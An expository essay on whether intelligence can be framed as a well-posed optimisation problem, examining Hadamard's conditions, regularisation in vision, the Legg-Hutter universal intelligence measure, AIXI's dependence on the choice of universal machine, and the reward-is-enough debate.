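# Whether intelligence can be modelled as a well-posed optimisation problem

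## What a well-posed optimisation problem is

An optimisation problem is the task of finding the best candidate in a set, given a rule that scores each one. Much of the theory of intelligence models an intelligent system as one that solves such problems. Economists describe a rational person as one who picks the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how much the person values an outcome. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains systems with rewards, describe a system that acts to collect as much reward as it can. This approach is attractive because, once someone has fixed the candidates and the scoring rule, the vague term "more intelligent" can be defined mathematically as "scores higher".

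Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far intelligence can be modelled as an optimisation problem. Such a model needs an objective (the scoring rule), a range of tasks, some starting assumptions, a solver with limited time and memory, and a problem stated in advance, and any of these might be impossible to specify fully. A model could also fit an intelligent system perfectly without explaining it. Mathematicians have an exact and fairly old standard for the narrower question of whether a problem's statement determines its answer. They call a problem that meets this standard well-posed.

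### The parts of the problem

The usual textbook form of an optimisation problem, which Boyd and Vandenberghe give in *Convex Optimization*, has three parts. The variable *x* is usually a list of numbers, and its possible values are the candidates. The objective *f*₀(*x*) is the score to be minimised. The constraints are inequalities and equations that an acceptable *x* must satisfy. A candidate that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and a feasible candidate is optimal if no other feasible candidate has a lower score.

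Suppose a farmer has 100 metres of fence and wants the largest rectangular field. Each candidate is a width and a length, the objective is the area (or minus the area, if the task is written as a minimisation), and the constraint is that the four sides add up to 100 metres. A field of 10 by 40 metres is feasible and has an area of 400 square metres. A field of 30 by 30 is larger but needs 120 metres of fence. The optimum is 25 by 25, with an area of 625. Nothing in the calculation shows that area was the right thing to maximise. If the farmer really needs shade or access to a stream, maximising area was the wrong problem, even though 25 by 25 solves it correctly.

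### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the standard for well-posed problems in 1902, with the equations of physics in mind. *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision*, by Bertero, Poggio and Torre, states it as three conditions: a solution exists for any data in the permitted class, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on the data. Continuous dependence means that the error in the solution shrinks to zero as the error in the data does.

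An optimisation problem can lack a solution in several ways. No number is both above 10 and below 5, so a problem with those constraints has no feasible candidate. There is no largest whole number because the scores have no upper bound. There is also no smallest positive number, even though the scores are bounded below by zero, because halving any candidate gives a better one.

The problem "find two numbers that sum to 10" fails the uniqueness condition because it has infinitely many solutions, such as 5 and 5, 3 and 7, or −90 and 100. Adding a requirement can make the solution unique. If the two numbers must also have the smallest possible sum of squares, the only solution is 5 and 5. If they must instead include as many zeros as possible, the solutions are 10 and 0 or 0 and 10, which are different from the first solution and still not unique.

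Stability is the easiest condition to overlook. The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001 have exactly one solution, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. If 2.001 changes to 2.002, a difference smaller than many instruments can measure, the solution becomes *x* = 0 and *y* = 2.

That pair of equations still passes Hadamard's test, because the solution changes continuously with the data, though a thousand times as fast. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned, and Bertero and colleagues stress that a well-posed problem can be ill-conditioned, which makes its solution very sensitive to noise. Continuity does fail when one computes the slope of a curve from imperfect measurements. Adding a ripple ε sin Ω*x*, with height ε and frequency Ω, moves the curve by at most ε but changes its slope by as much as ε times Ω. A ripple one thousandth of a unit high with a frequency of one million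 changes the slope by up to 1,000, and a faster ripple of the same height changes it by more. However accurate the measurements are, the error in the slope has no limit. In practice, extremely ill-conditioned problems need the same treatment as ill-posed ones.

Tykhonov well-posedness is a version of the standard for optimisation. Chen, Hoang and Long (2023), in *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems*, trace it to work by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tykhonov (or Tikhonov) in the early 1960s. It requires that there be a single best candidate, and that any sequence of candidates whose scores approach the best score also approach that candidate. Minimising the score *x*²e^(−*x*) meets the first requirement but not the second. The unique best choice is *x* = 0, which scores exactly zero, but the score also approaches zero as *x* grows. At *x* = 20 it is already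 below one millionth, so a search that stops within a millionth of the best score could return 20 rather than 0.

Whether a problem is well-posed also depends on which candidates are allowed. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the task is to minimise a score that, for lists with finitely many non-zero entries, is the sum of the entries. The sum can fall without limit, so no solution exists. If we allow only lists with a non-negative first entry and zeros everywhere else, the list of all zeros is the only solution, and it is stable. Chen and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage of looking for solutions along chosen directions, but the problem became well-posed because someone chose the direction.

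### Repairing an ill-posed problem

Vision fails Hadamard's conditions, and researchers in the 1980s worked out in detail how to deal with this. *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision* (Poggio and Torre, 1984) described early vision, the first stage of visual processing, as inverse optics. Optics computes the image that a scene produces, while a visual system must recover the scene from the image. Many three-dimensional scenes can produce the same flat image. For example, a small ball close by and a large ball far away can produce the same disc.

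The standard repair has the name regularisation: one adds an assumption about what the solution is like, strong enough to select one stable answer. In the form that Poggio and Hurlbert (1984) use in *Associative Learning of Standard Regularizing Operators in Early Vision*, the task is to find the scene *z* that minimises

‖*Az* − *y*‖² + λ‖*Pz*‖².

Here *y* is the image and *A* is the known operation that turns scenes into images, so the first term measures how badly a proposed scene fits the data. The second term is a penalty. *P* might measure how sharply a surface bends, which makes the penalty small for smooth surfaces and large for crumpled ones. The number λ sets how much satisfying the assumption matters relative to fitting the data.

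The numerical examples above show how regularisation works. For two numbers that should sum to 10, with a penalty on their squares, the regularised answer is 10/(2 + λ) for each. With λ close to zero, this gives about 5 and 5. With λ at 0.5, it gives 4 and 4, which no longer sum to 10 because the penalty pulls both numbers toward zero. For the unstable pair of equations, the same kind of penalty with λ at 0.01 gives about 0.997 and 0.998 whether the last number is 2.001 or 2.002, so the answer no longer jumps. But if the true values were 0 and 2, the regularised answer would be wrong by a wide margin, and small changes in the data would barely change that error.

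Vision offers a physical example of that mistake. When a straight edge moves behind a narrow opening, an observer can measure only the motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding along its own length changes nothing in view. A vertical edge that moves 3 units right and 4 units up each second therefore looks the same as one that moves only 3 units right. One way to make the solution unique is to choose the smallest velocity that fits the measurement. This sets the motion along the edge to zero and gives a speed of 3 units per second, when the true speed is 5. The problem is now well-posed, but Bertero and colleagues remark that the solution has no physical relevance.

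Ellen Hildreth proposed the better assumption that velocity varies as little as possible along a contour. With noise-free data, this recovers the true motion of any contour that moves without rotating, and of a rigid polygon however it moves. Bertero and colleagues see no reason to expect the same success in general. Smoothness fails outright in stereo vision, where the brain or computer judges depth from the small offsets between two images, because depth jumps at the border of an object and part of the background is visible to only one eye. They argue that the choice of penalty has to come from the physics of the scene, since mathematics alone cannot supply it. Regularisation also cannot create information that the data lacked.

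More information, when it is available, is a better remedy for an ill-posed problem than added assumptions. The shading in a single photograph gives only one equation for the two unknown slopes at each point on a surface, but photographs under three different lights can determine the slopes without assuming that the surface is smooth.

Learning from examples has the same structure as vision. The examples do not determine what the learner should do in new cases, so something else must. Bertero and colleagues give the telephone directory as the limiting case. Knowing a thousand people's numbers does not help in guessing the next person's, because similar names do not have similar numbers. Where similar inputs do have similar outputs, a learner can generalise by assuming smoothness, and that assumption partly determines its answers in new cases.

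### When failing the test does no harm

A problem can be ill-posed without being defective. If two routes to the station take exactly ten minutes each, "find the fastest route" violates uniqueness, but either route will do.

Instability can be just as harmless. Suppose the task is to choose a number *x* between −1 and 1 so as to make *t* times *x* as large as possible, where *t* is given. If *t* is 0.001 the best choice is 1, and if *t* is −0.001 the best choice is −1. A tiny change in the data has thrown the best choice from one end of the range to the other. The best score is 0.001 in both cases, and as *t* passes through zero it changes smoothly. Claude Berge proved in 1959 that this is typical: if the score is continuous and the set of candidates is closed, bounded and varies continuously with the data, the best score is continuous too, though the best choice may jump. (In infinite dimensions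 the requirement on the set of candidates is somewhat stronger.)

How much failing Hadamard's test matters depends on the model's purpose. An engineer who cares only about performance can accept ties and jumps, but a psychologist who hopes to predict a person's behaviour from their objective cannot, because a tied objective doesn't determine what the person will do. Even a well-posed problem may be impossible to solve in practice, since the test covers whether the answer exists and is stable, not how long it takes to find. The test also presupposes a defined problem, whereas in Herbert Simon's "ill-structured problems" the goal or the options are themselves unclear at the outset.

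### Agents, rewards and priors

To apply this to intelligence, theorists describe an agent interacting with an environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment receives them and returns observations. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the agent is the control program, and the environment includes the floor, the furniture and the dust. At each step the agent also receives a reward, which is a number such as the grams of dust just collected. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations.

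The search for intelligent behaviour now has the form of an optimisation problem. The candidates are policies, the score is the total reward over time, and the constraints might include the size of the program or the speed of its processor. Even in a toy case with two possible actions, two possible observations and ten steps, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 different records of observation, so the number of policies is 2 to the power 1,023, which has 308 digits. A best policy exists because the set is finite, but finding it by checking each one is infeasible.

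If the agent runs forever, a solution may not exist. One gram of dust at every step adds up to infinity, and so does two grams, so the totals can't rank a good cleaner above a bad one. A common fix is to discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the two totals become 10 and 20. But the factor is another added assumption, and it affects the answer. Suppose an agent can have 1 gram now or 2 grams after five steps. With a factor of 0.9 it should wait, because the later reward is worth about 1.18 grams now. With a factor of 0.8 the later reward is worth only about 0.66 grams, so the agent should take the single gram.

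Usually the agent does not know which environment it is in. A prior is a set of weights on the possible environments, set before any evidence arrives. Suppose most of the dust is in either the kitchen or the hall, and the cleaner has time for only one room. It will collect 10 grams if it guesses right and 2 if it guesses wrong. With a prior of 70% on the kitchen, going there yields 7.6 grams on average and going to the hall yields 4.4, so the best policy is to clean the kitchen. If the prior were reversed, the best policy would be to clean the hall. Regularisation can often be rewritten as a prior. For example, a preference for smooth solutions becomes a prior that makes smooth solutions more probable. The most ambitious proposal of this type is an idealised agent called AIXI, whose prior covers every environment a computer could simulate.

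### Four claims about intelligence and optimisation

Someone who connects intelligence with optimisation might mean that intelligence *is* optimisation, so that being intelligent consists only in finding high-scoring candidates. A more modest claim is that intelligence can be *described* as optimisation, meaning that one can write down a problem whose solution matches what the system does. One can also claim that optimisation can *produce* intelligence, as training or natural selection might, or that it *explains* intelligence, in the sense that the objective and the constraints are the reason the system behaves as it does. Writers easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

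Description is the least demanding use of optimisation. Boyd and Vandenberghe list things that scientists model as solving optimisation problems, including people who maximise expected utility, organisms that maximise reproductive success, the reaction rates in a cell and the currents in a circuit. If you send ten amperes into two identical wires connected side by side, five will flow through each. That division minimises the heat the wires give off, which is proportional to the sum of the squared currents, and it is also the answer to the earlier puzzle about two numbers that sum to 10. Nobody thinks the wires are intelligent or looking for anything. One can describe any behaviour this way by assigning a score of 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Such a description has content only if its author fixes the objective beforehand, or at least keeps it simple enough that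 some behaviour would have contradicted it.

Poggio and Hurlbert's 1984 result illustrates how a system can produce the solution to an optimisation problem without searching for it. They showed that when the data and the scene are lists of numbers and the penalty is quadratic, as in the formula above, the regularised solution is always a fixed matrix *S* multiplied by the image data. Given enough images paired with their correct solutions, one can estimate *S* by choosing the matrix that minimises the squared errors on those examples, without writing down the smoothness penalty. The finished system performs one multiplication and compares no candidates. Its output still minimises misfit plus roughness, and *S* was chosen by solving a different problem, minimising the errors on the examples, but the system solves neither problem by search when it runs. The argument covers linear systems of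 this sort. A more complicated learned system might well contain a search of its own, and one would have to look inside it to find out.

The claim that intelligence is optimisation needs more than either of these. Its defenders have to explain why the two wires do not count as intelligent, perhaps because they solve only one problem, and show that nothing could be intelligent without optimising. Even if that claim is doubtful, optimisation could still produce intelligence. A person whose choices fit no consistent objective may still owe their abilities to natural selection.

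A model meant to explain vision needs a different test again. Poggio and Koch (1985), in *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision*, derived electrical and chemical networks that carry out regularisation and suggested that local circuits of neurons may work similarly. They left the question of whether biological vision exploits such principles to studies of human perception. The informative studies would use scenes where the smoothness assumption is false. A visual system that relies on smoothness and one that recovers depth by some other means could give the same correct answer on a smooth surface, but at a sharp edge the first should make the mistake that its penalty predicts.

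## Universal intelligence: the fullest attempt at a specification

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most complete attempt to state the problem that an intelligent agent solves. It surveys definitions proposed by psychologists and computer scientists and condenses them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then gives each phrase an exact mathematical meaning, which yields a one-line formula for scoring agents. An agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, so the formula also defines a candidate for the most intelligent possible agent.

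### The measure, term by term

A tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines, so Legg and Hutter use the animal trainer's method and let the agent learn which actions earn rewards. In their Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins at each step, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guessed the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time, while guessing none or guessing two is each right a quarter of the time. With biased coins, an agent that keeps count can learn to do better. The environment's rules define the goal by determining when the agent receives a reward. Legg and Hutter assume that rewards can express any goal that matters.

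V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. A discount factor usually keeps this total finite when the interaction never ends, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks. With a factor of 0.95, the agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead, and for any factor, some task needs a longer view. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount factor and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The relative weight of early and late reward must still be chosen, but it is now part of each environment's definition.

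The "wide range" consists of all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Games of chance qualify, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the toss. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one.

The formula also has to weight the environments it averages over. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The uneven weights are also why they set aside the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages that count every problem equally. Intelligence tests rely on Occam's razor too. Most people continue the series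 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but then gives 58.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost always have a high one, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. The weight of an environment is 2^(−*K*(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The universal intelligence of a policy is then

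Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the permitted environments.

Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. Policy 1 scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while policy 2 scores 0.5 in both. If A has a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, policy 1 is more intelligent, with 0.69 against 0.50. If the weights are swapped, policy 1 gets only 0.41 and policy 2 is more intelligent. The order changes when the weight on A passes 3/7, or about 0.43, even though neither policy's behaviour has changed.

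With the full set of environments, the measure seems to rank simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. It would still fail at some easy tasks. In their example of a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward immediately for resting at the bottom. Climbing brings no reward until the agent slides down, when it gets sixteen times the reward it would have received for resting at that step. A program that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom except when it acts at random, but one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

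Because Υ is an average, the more intelligent choice can turn out worse. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has seen the pattern and answers "yes", and the stranger, who had planned this from the start, shoots them. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, but that verdict holds only if the version of the game with the shooting has less weight than the harmless one.

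### The agent with the highest score

AIXI is the policy that maximises Υ. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the action it takes at step *k* of a life of *m* steps as

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length. The last sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly the observations and rewards specified. This sum is an interactive version of the prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 for prediction. His prior gives a string the total of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with it. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The sums to its left average over what the environment might return at each future step, and the maximums that alternate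 with them represent the agent then choosing its best action. "Arg max" selects the present action that leads to the highest result.

AIXI learns because programs that contradict its experience drop out of the sum. Suppose only two programs fit everything it has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, the longer one's probability rises to 100%.

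In 2009 Hutter remarked that the problem of artificial intelligence had not yet been well defined, and offered AIXI as a possible definition. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, went further and called AIXI "essentially unique" and "completely defined", rather than a framework with gaps to fill in later. Hadamard's conditions for well-posedness are one way to check this claim.

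### AIXI against Hadamard's conditions

If the measure discounts future rewards, then under fairly mild assumptions an optimal policy exists for every environment in the class and for any weighted mixture of them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that the discounts add up to a finite total, and that the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward.

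With other objectives, an optimal policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions that score a whole history of actions and percepts. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. In their counterexample, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, and never pressing gives 0. Pressing one step later always gives a larger reward, so no policy is optimal. Continuity fails because never pressing has utility 0 and pressing at step 1,001 has utility above 0.999, even though the two histories agree for the first 1,000 steps.

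Wyeth and Hutter also examine a less obvious gap in the definition. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities in AIXI's mixture may add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what happens next, and the choice can change which policy is best. In one of their examples, a cautious action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the cautious action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, and a pessimist fills the gap with the lowest available reward of 1 at each step, always choosing the risky action has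 a value of 4/3, so it is the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

AIXI fails the uniqueness condition whenever two actions tie for the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter allow any way of breaking the tie. The tie is harmless, as with the two equally fast routes to the station, but it leaves some of AIXI's behaviour unspecified.

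The score is stable under small changes to the weights. For any fixed policy, Υ is a weighted sum of numbers between 0 and 1, so changing the weights by 0.01 in total changes the score by at most 0.01. The best policy can still jump, as it does when the weight on A passes 3/7, but only between policies whose scores are almost tied, so small errors in the weights do little harm. However, the specification doesn't determine the weights, because they depend on the universal Turing machine, which the formula leaves open.

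No program can compute AIXI exactly, because none can compute *K* for every object. Hadamard's test doesn't cover computability, and a program could in principle score almost as well as AIXI. Leike and Hutter point out that it could store AIXI's first actions in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a table covering 44 steps would come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. But even with only two possible percepts, that table would have about 18 trillion entries, and someone would have to work out the action for each.

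### What a bad choice of machine can do

A universal machine with the rules of chess built in could make chess a one-bit program, while another might need thousands of bits. The invariance theorem limits such differences. If each machine can imitate the other with an interpreter of at most *c* bits, the complexity of any object differs by at most *c* bits between them. An interpreter of 100 bits hardly matters for an object that needs a billion bits. But the weights are powers of two, so the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about 10³⁰.

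Solomonoff's method of prediction still works after such changes. When it predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is. The predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent's actions determine what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable invariance theorem. They construct two kinds of prior that give every computable environment some positive weight, as a universal prior must, and still make the agent perform badly.

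The first is the indifference prior. Suppose an agent lives for *m* steps and presses one of two buttons at each step. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal machine so that it reads the first *m* bits of every program as a key. The new machine swaps the two buttons at each step where the key has a 1, then runs the rest of the program as usual. It is still universal, because an all-zero key changes nothing. Every program now comes with every possible key, and all the keys have equal weight. Whichever button the agent presses, half of the weight is on versions in which the environment receives the other one, and the key's earlier bits give no information about the next. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so every policy counts as an AIXI.

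To construct the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's policy of never leaving the kitchen. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. They define an environment, ν, that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it, which they call going to hell. The dogmatic prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is any small positive number. It is still universal, because ξ contributes a little weight to every computable environment.

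With ε at 0.05, the robot initially assigns a probability of about 95.2% to ν and 4.8% to ξ. Leaving the kitchen is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.048, however much dust is in the hall. Staying has the same value in both. As long as that value is above 0.05, staying is the only optimal action.

The robot's observations can't correct this bad prior, as evidence normally would, because everything that can happen in the kitchen is equally probable under ν and ξ. Each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the odds stay at 20 to 1, and after a million steps the robot is exactly as sure of hell as it was at the start. It could distinguish the two only by going to the hall, which it never does. It might leave if the kitchen's prospects fell to 0.05 or lower, because it would then have little to lose.

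In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

The intelligence scores have the same problem. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some universal prior gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum, so even "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy. An AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. An unchanged AIXI can also score badly if the measure is changed. For example, the measure could put 99% of its weight on an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and gives full reward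 forever if it is any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property that doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always presses the same button, so the property is no evidence of intelligence. Suppose a rival did at least as well as some policy everywhere and better somewhere. Then there is a history after which the two first choose different actions. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that chooses the first policy's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, a contradiction. This environment is computable even if the policies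 aren't, because its program needs only one finite history and one action.

### Attempts to select the weights

AIXI's defenders can reply that nobody would choose these priors, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. The indifference machine has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and the proof doesn't apply if the agent lives longer than the *m* steps its designer had in mind. But over a short life, prediction also depends on a sensible machine. With the indifference machine, every sequence would have a complexity greater than *m*, so the bound on errors would allow Solomonoff's predictor to be wrong at every one of those *m* steps.

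One way to exclude unnatural machines is to require that the machine and some standard reference machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter's calculations suggest that a dogmatic machine can pass this test. For ε at 0.05, it needs at most 5 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits is at most a constant plus the complexities of the ordinary machine, the dogmatic policy and ε, and all of these can be small if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. The test also presupposes a reference machine, which must itself be chosen.

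In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. His method, as Leike and Hutter describe it, gives each machine a probability of simulating every other machine, which is higher when the interpreter is shorter. If one followed these simulations from machine to machine, the share of time spent on each might settle into a stable pattern, called a stationary distribution. Those shares could have served as objective weights for the machines, but Müller found that no stationary distribution exists.

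Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the choice was among simple machines. The 2015 theorems don't refute this expectation, because they concern specially constructed machines and don't survey simple ones. They do mean that it needs a proof. In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter called identifying natural machines the most important problem in universal induction and probably also the hardest.

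The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the preference for simplicity itself. They call the word "simplicity" vague and say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Kolmogorov complexity gives the word a precise meaning, but only after someone has chosen a machine. Arithmetic gives some support to such a preference. If infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, only finitely many of them can have a weight above any given level, so in any list of all environments the weights must eventually become tiny. But this is true whatever the order of the list, so it gives no reason to put any particular environments first.

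Legg and Hutter could also answer that the weights are part of what "intelligence" means, rather than a belief about the world, because they want a measure that favours agents who apply Occam's razor well. Dominitz and Manski's objection would then be much weaker, since a definition doesn't have to be true of the universe. But each universal machine would give its own definition of intelligence, and the 2015 theorems show how much those definitions can differ.

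Another response is to keep the weights and change the agent. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and must rely on its prior. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, explores more than AIXI. Averaged over time, the gap between the reward BayesExp can expect and the most that any policy could expect from the same position shrinks to zero, whichever machine is used.

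This guarantee is weak because it compares the agent only with the best policy "from the same position". An agent that has fallen into a pit where no action earns any reward satisfies it, because the best policy in the pit also earns nothing. BayesExp must also try actions that it knows will very likely lose reward or be dangerous. Leike and Hutter doubt that the guarantee is a good standard for intelligence, and it doesn't support Υ as a measure, since AIXI has the highest Υ and lacks the guarantee. A stronger guarantee holds for ordinary Bayesian agents that look further and further ahead as time passes, in worlds where the agent can always see which state it is in and every state remains reachable, so no mistake is permanent.

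### How the theory's proponents state it now

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report treats AIXI as the theoretical upper end of a scale of intelligence. It uses the Legg-Hutter score to give the scale a formal basis and doesn't try to calculate the score for real systems. According to the report, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. A more specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but the report holds that AIXI would do better as the set grew to cover all computable tasks.

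Genewein and colleagues list three core assumptions: the environment is computable, the prior is Solomonoff's, and someone has specified a time horizon or a way of discounting future rewards. They concede that endless tasks have no uniquely correct balance between near and distant rewards, but they say the choice of prior isn't arbitrary because it follows from first principles in the mathematics of information. Those principles can justify giving more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length still depends on the choice of universal machine.

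They acknowledge several shortcomings. AIXI is incomputable, and its theory has been hard to turn into practical algorithms. The agent also falls outside the class of environments it considers, so it can't reason about a world that contains itself. And an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. They mention a mild remedy, which is to choose a different universal machine that shifts weight towards the worlds that matter. They add that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate between any two, but that it may make a difference in practice.

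The argument from a fixed-length interpreter is sound for measuring complexity, and for prediction over a long enough time, but not for how an agent acts. The robot in the kitchen has a universal prior and unlimited observations, yet it never learns about the hall as long as the kitchen keeps yielding reward.

For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This would help with the robot. If its history included records of trips to the hall that ended well, they would rule out the hell that kept it in the kitchen. A dogmatic prior could still survive if it were built around a policy that matches every recorded action and then stays in the kitchen. But as the records grew longer and more varied, such a policy would usually need a longer program, and the prior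 would look more contrived. Someone would also have to decide which sources are interesting, and that decision would influence which environments the trained system treats as likely.

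## The objective: whether goals reduce to one number

Legg and Hutter assumed that rewards can express any goal that matters. Without this assumption, neither their measure nor AIXI would cover intelligence in general. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had proposed a similar idea in 2004, which researchers now call the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If Sutton is right, someone could in principle write any goal as an objective of this form.

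The reward hypothesis is about goals, not intelligence. Sutton and three other DeepMind researchers later went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), suggesting that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

### Why maximising reward might be enough

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry. To get much of that reward, the squirrel must tell good nuts from bad ones, get them out from under leaves, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. AI researchers have usually treated perception, planning, memory and social intelligence as separate problems with separate objectives. The paper argues that in the squirrel they all serve one objective, which also explains why the squirrel has them. Similarly, an animal learns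 to tell crocodiles from logs because otherwise it may be eaten.

Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier programmers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack against defence, although the reward depended only on the result. The same method produced a different set of skills in chess.

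Silver and colleagues think that in a complex enough world, almost any reward would be enough to produce intelligence. An agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually start a pebble-collecting company.

The first step of this argument is nearly true by definition. If a high reward requires some ability, then every agent with a high reward has that ability. The open questions are whether a given environment demands the ability and whether a learner will find a policy that has it. If a robot is rewarded for collecting round pebbles on a beach with more of them than it could pick up in its lifetime, the best policy may not require knowledge of tides or help from others. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. They accept that one can construct environments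 where learning fails, and that Go and Atari games are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

### Several aims and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that intelligent agents maximise reward but deny that the reward can always be a single number (a scalar). They concede that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language, but argue that social intelligence and the richer uses of language require an agent to balance conflicting aims, such as persuading someone today without losing their trust. They therefore think the reward should be a list of numbers, one for each aim.

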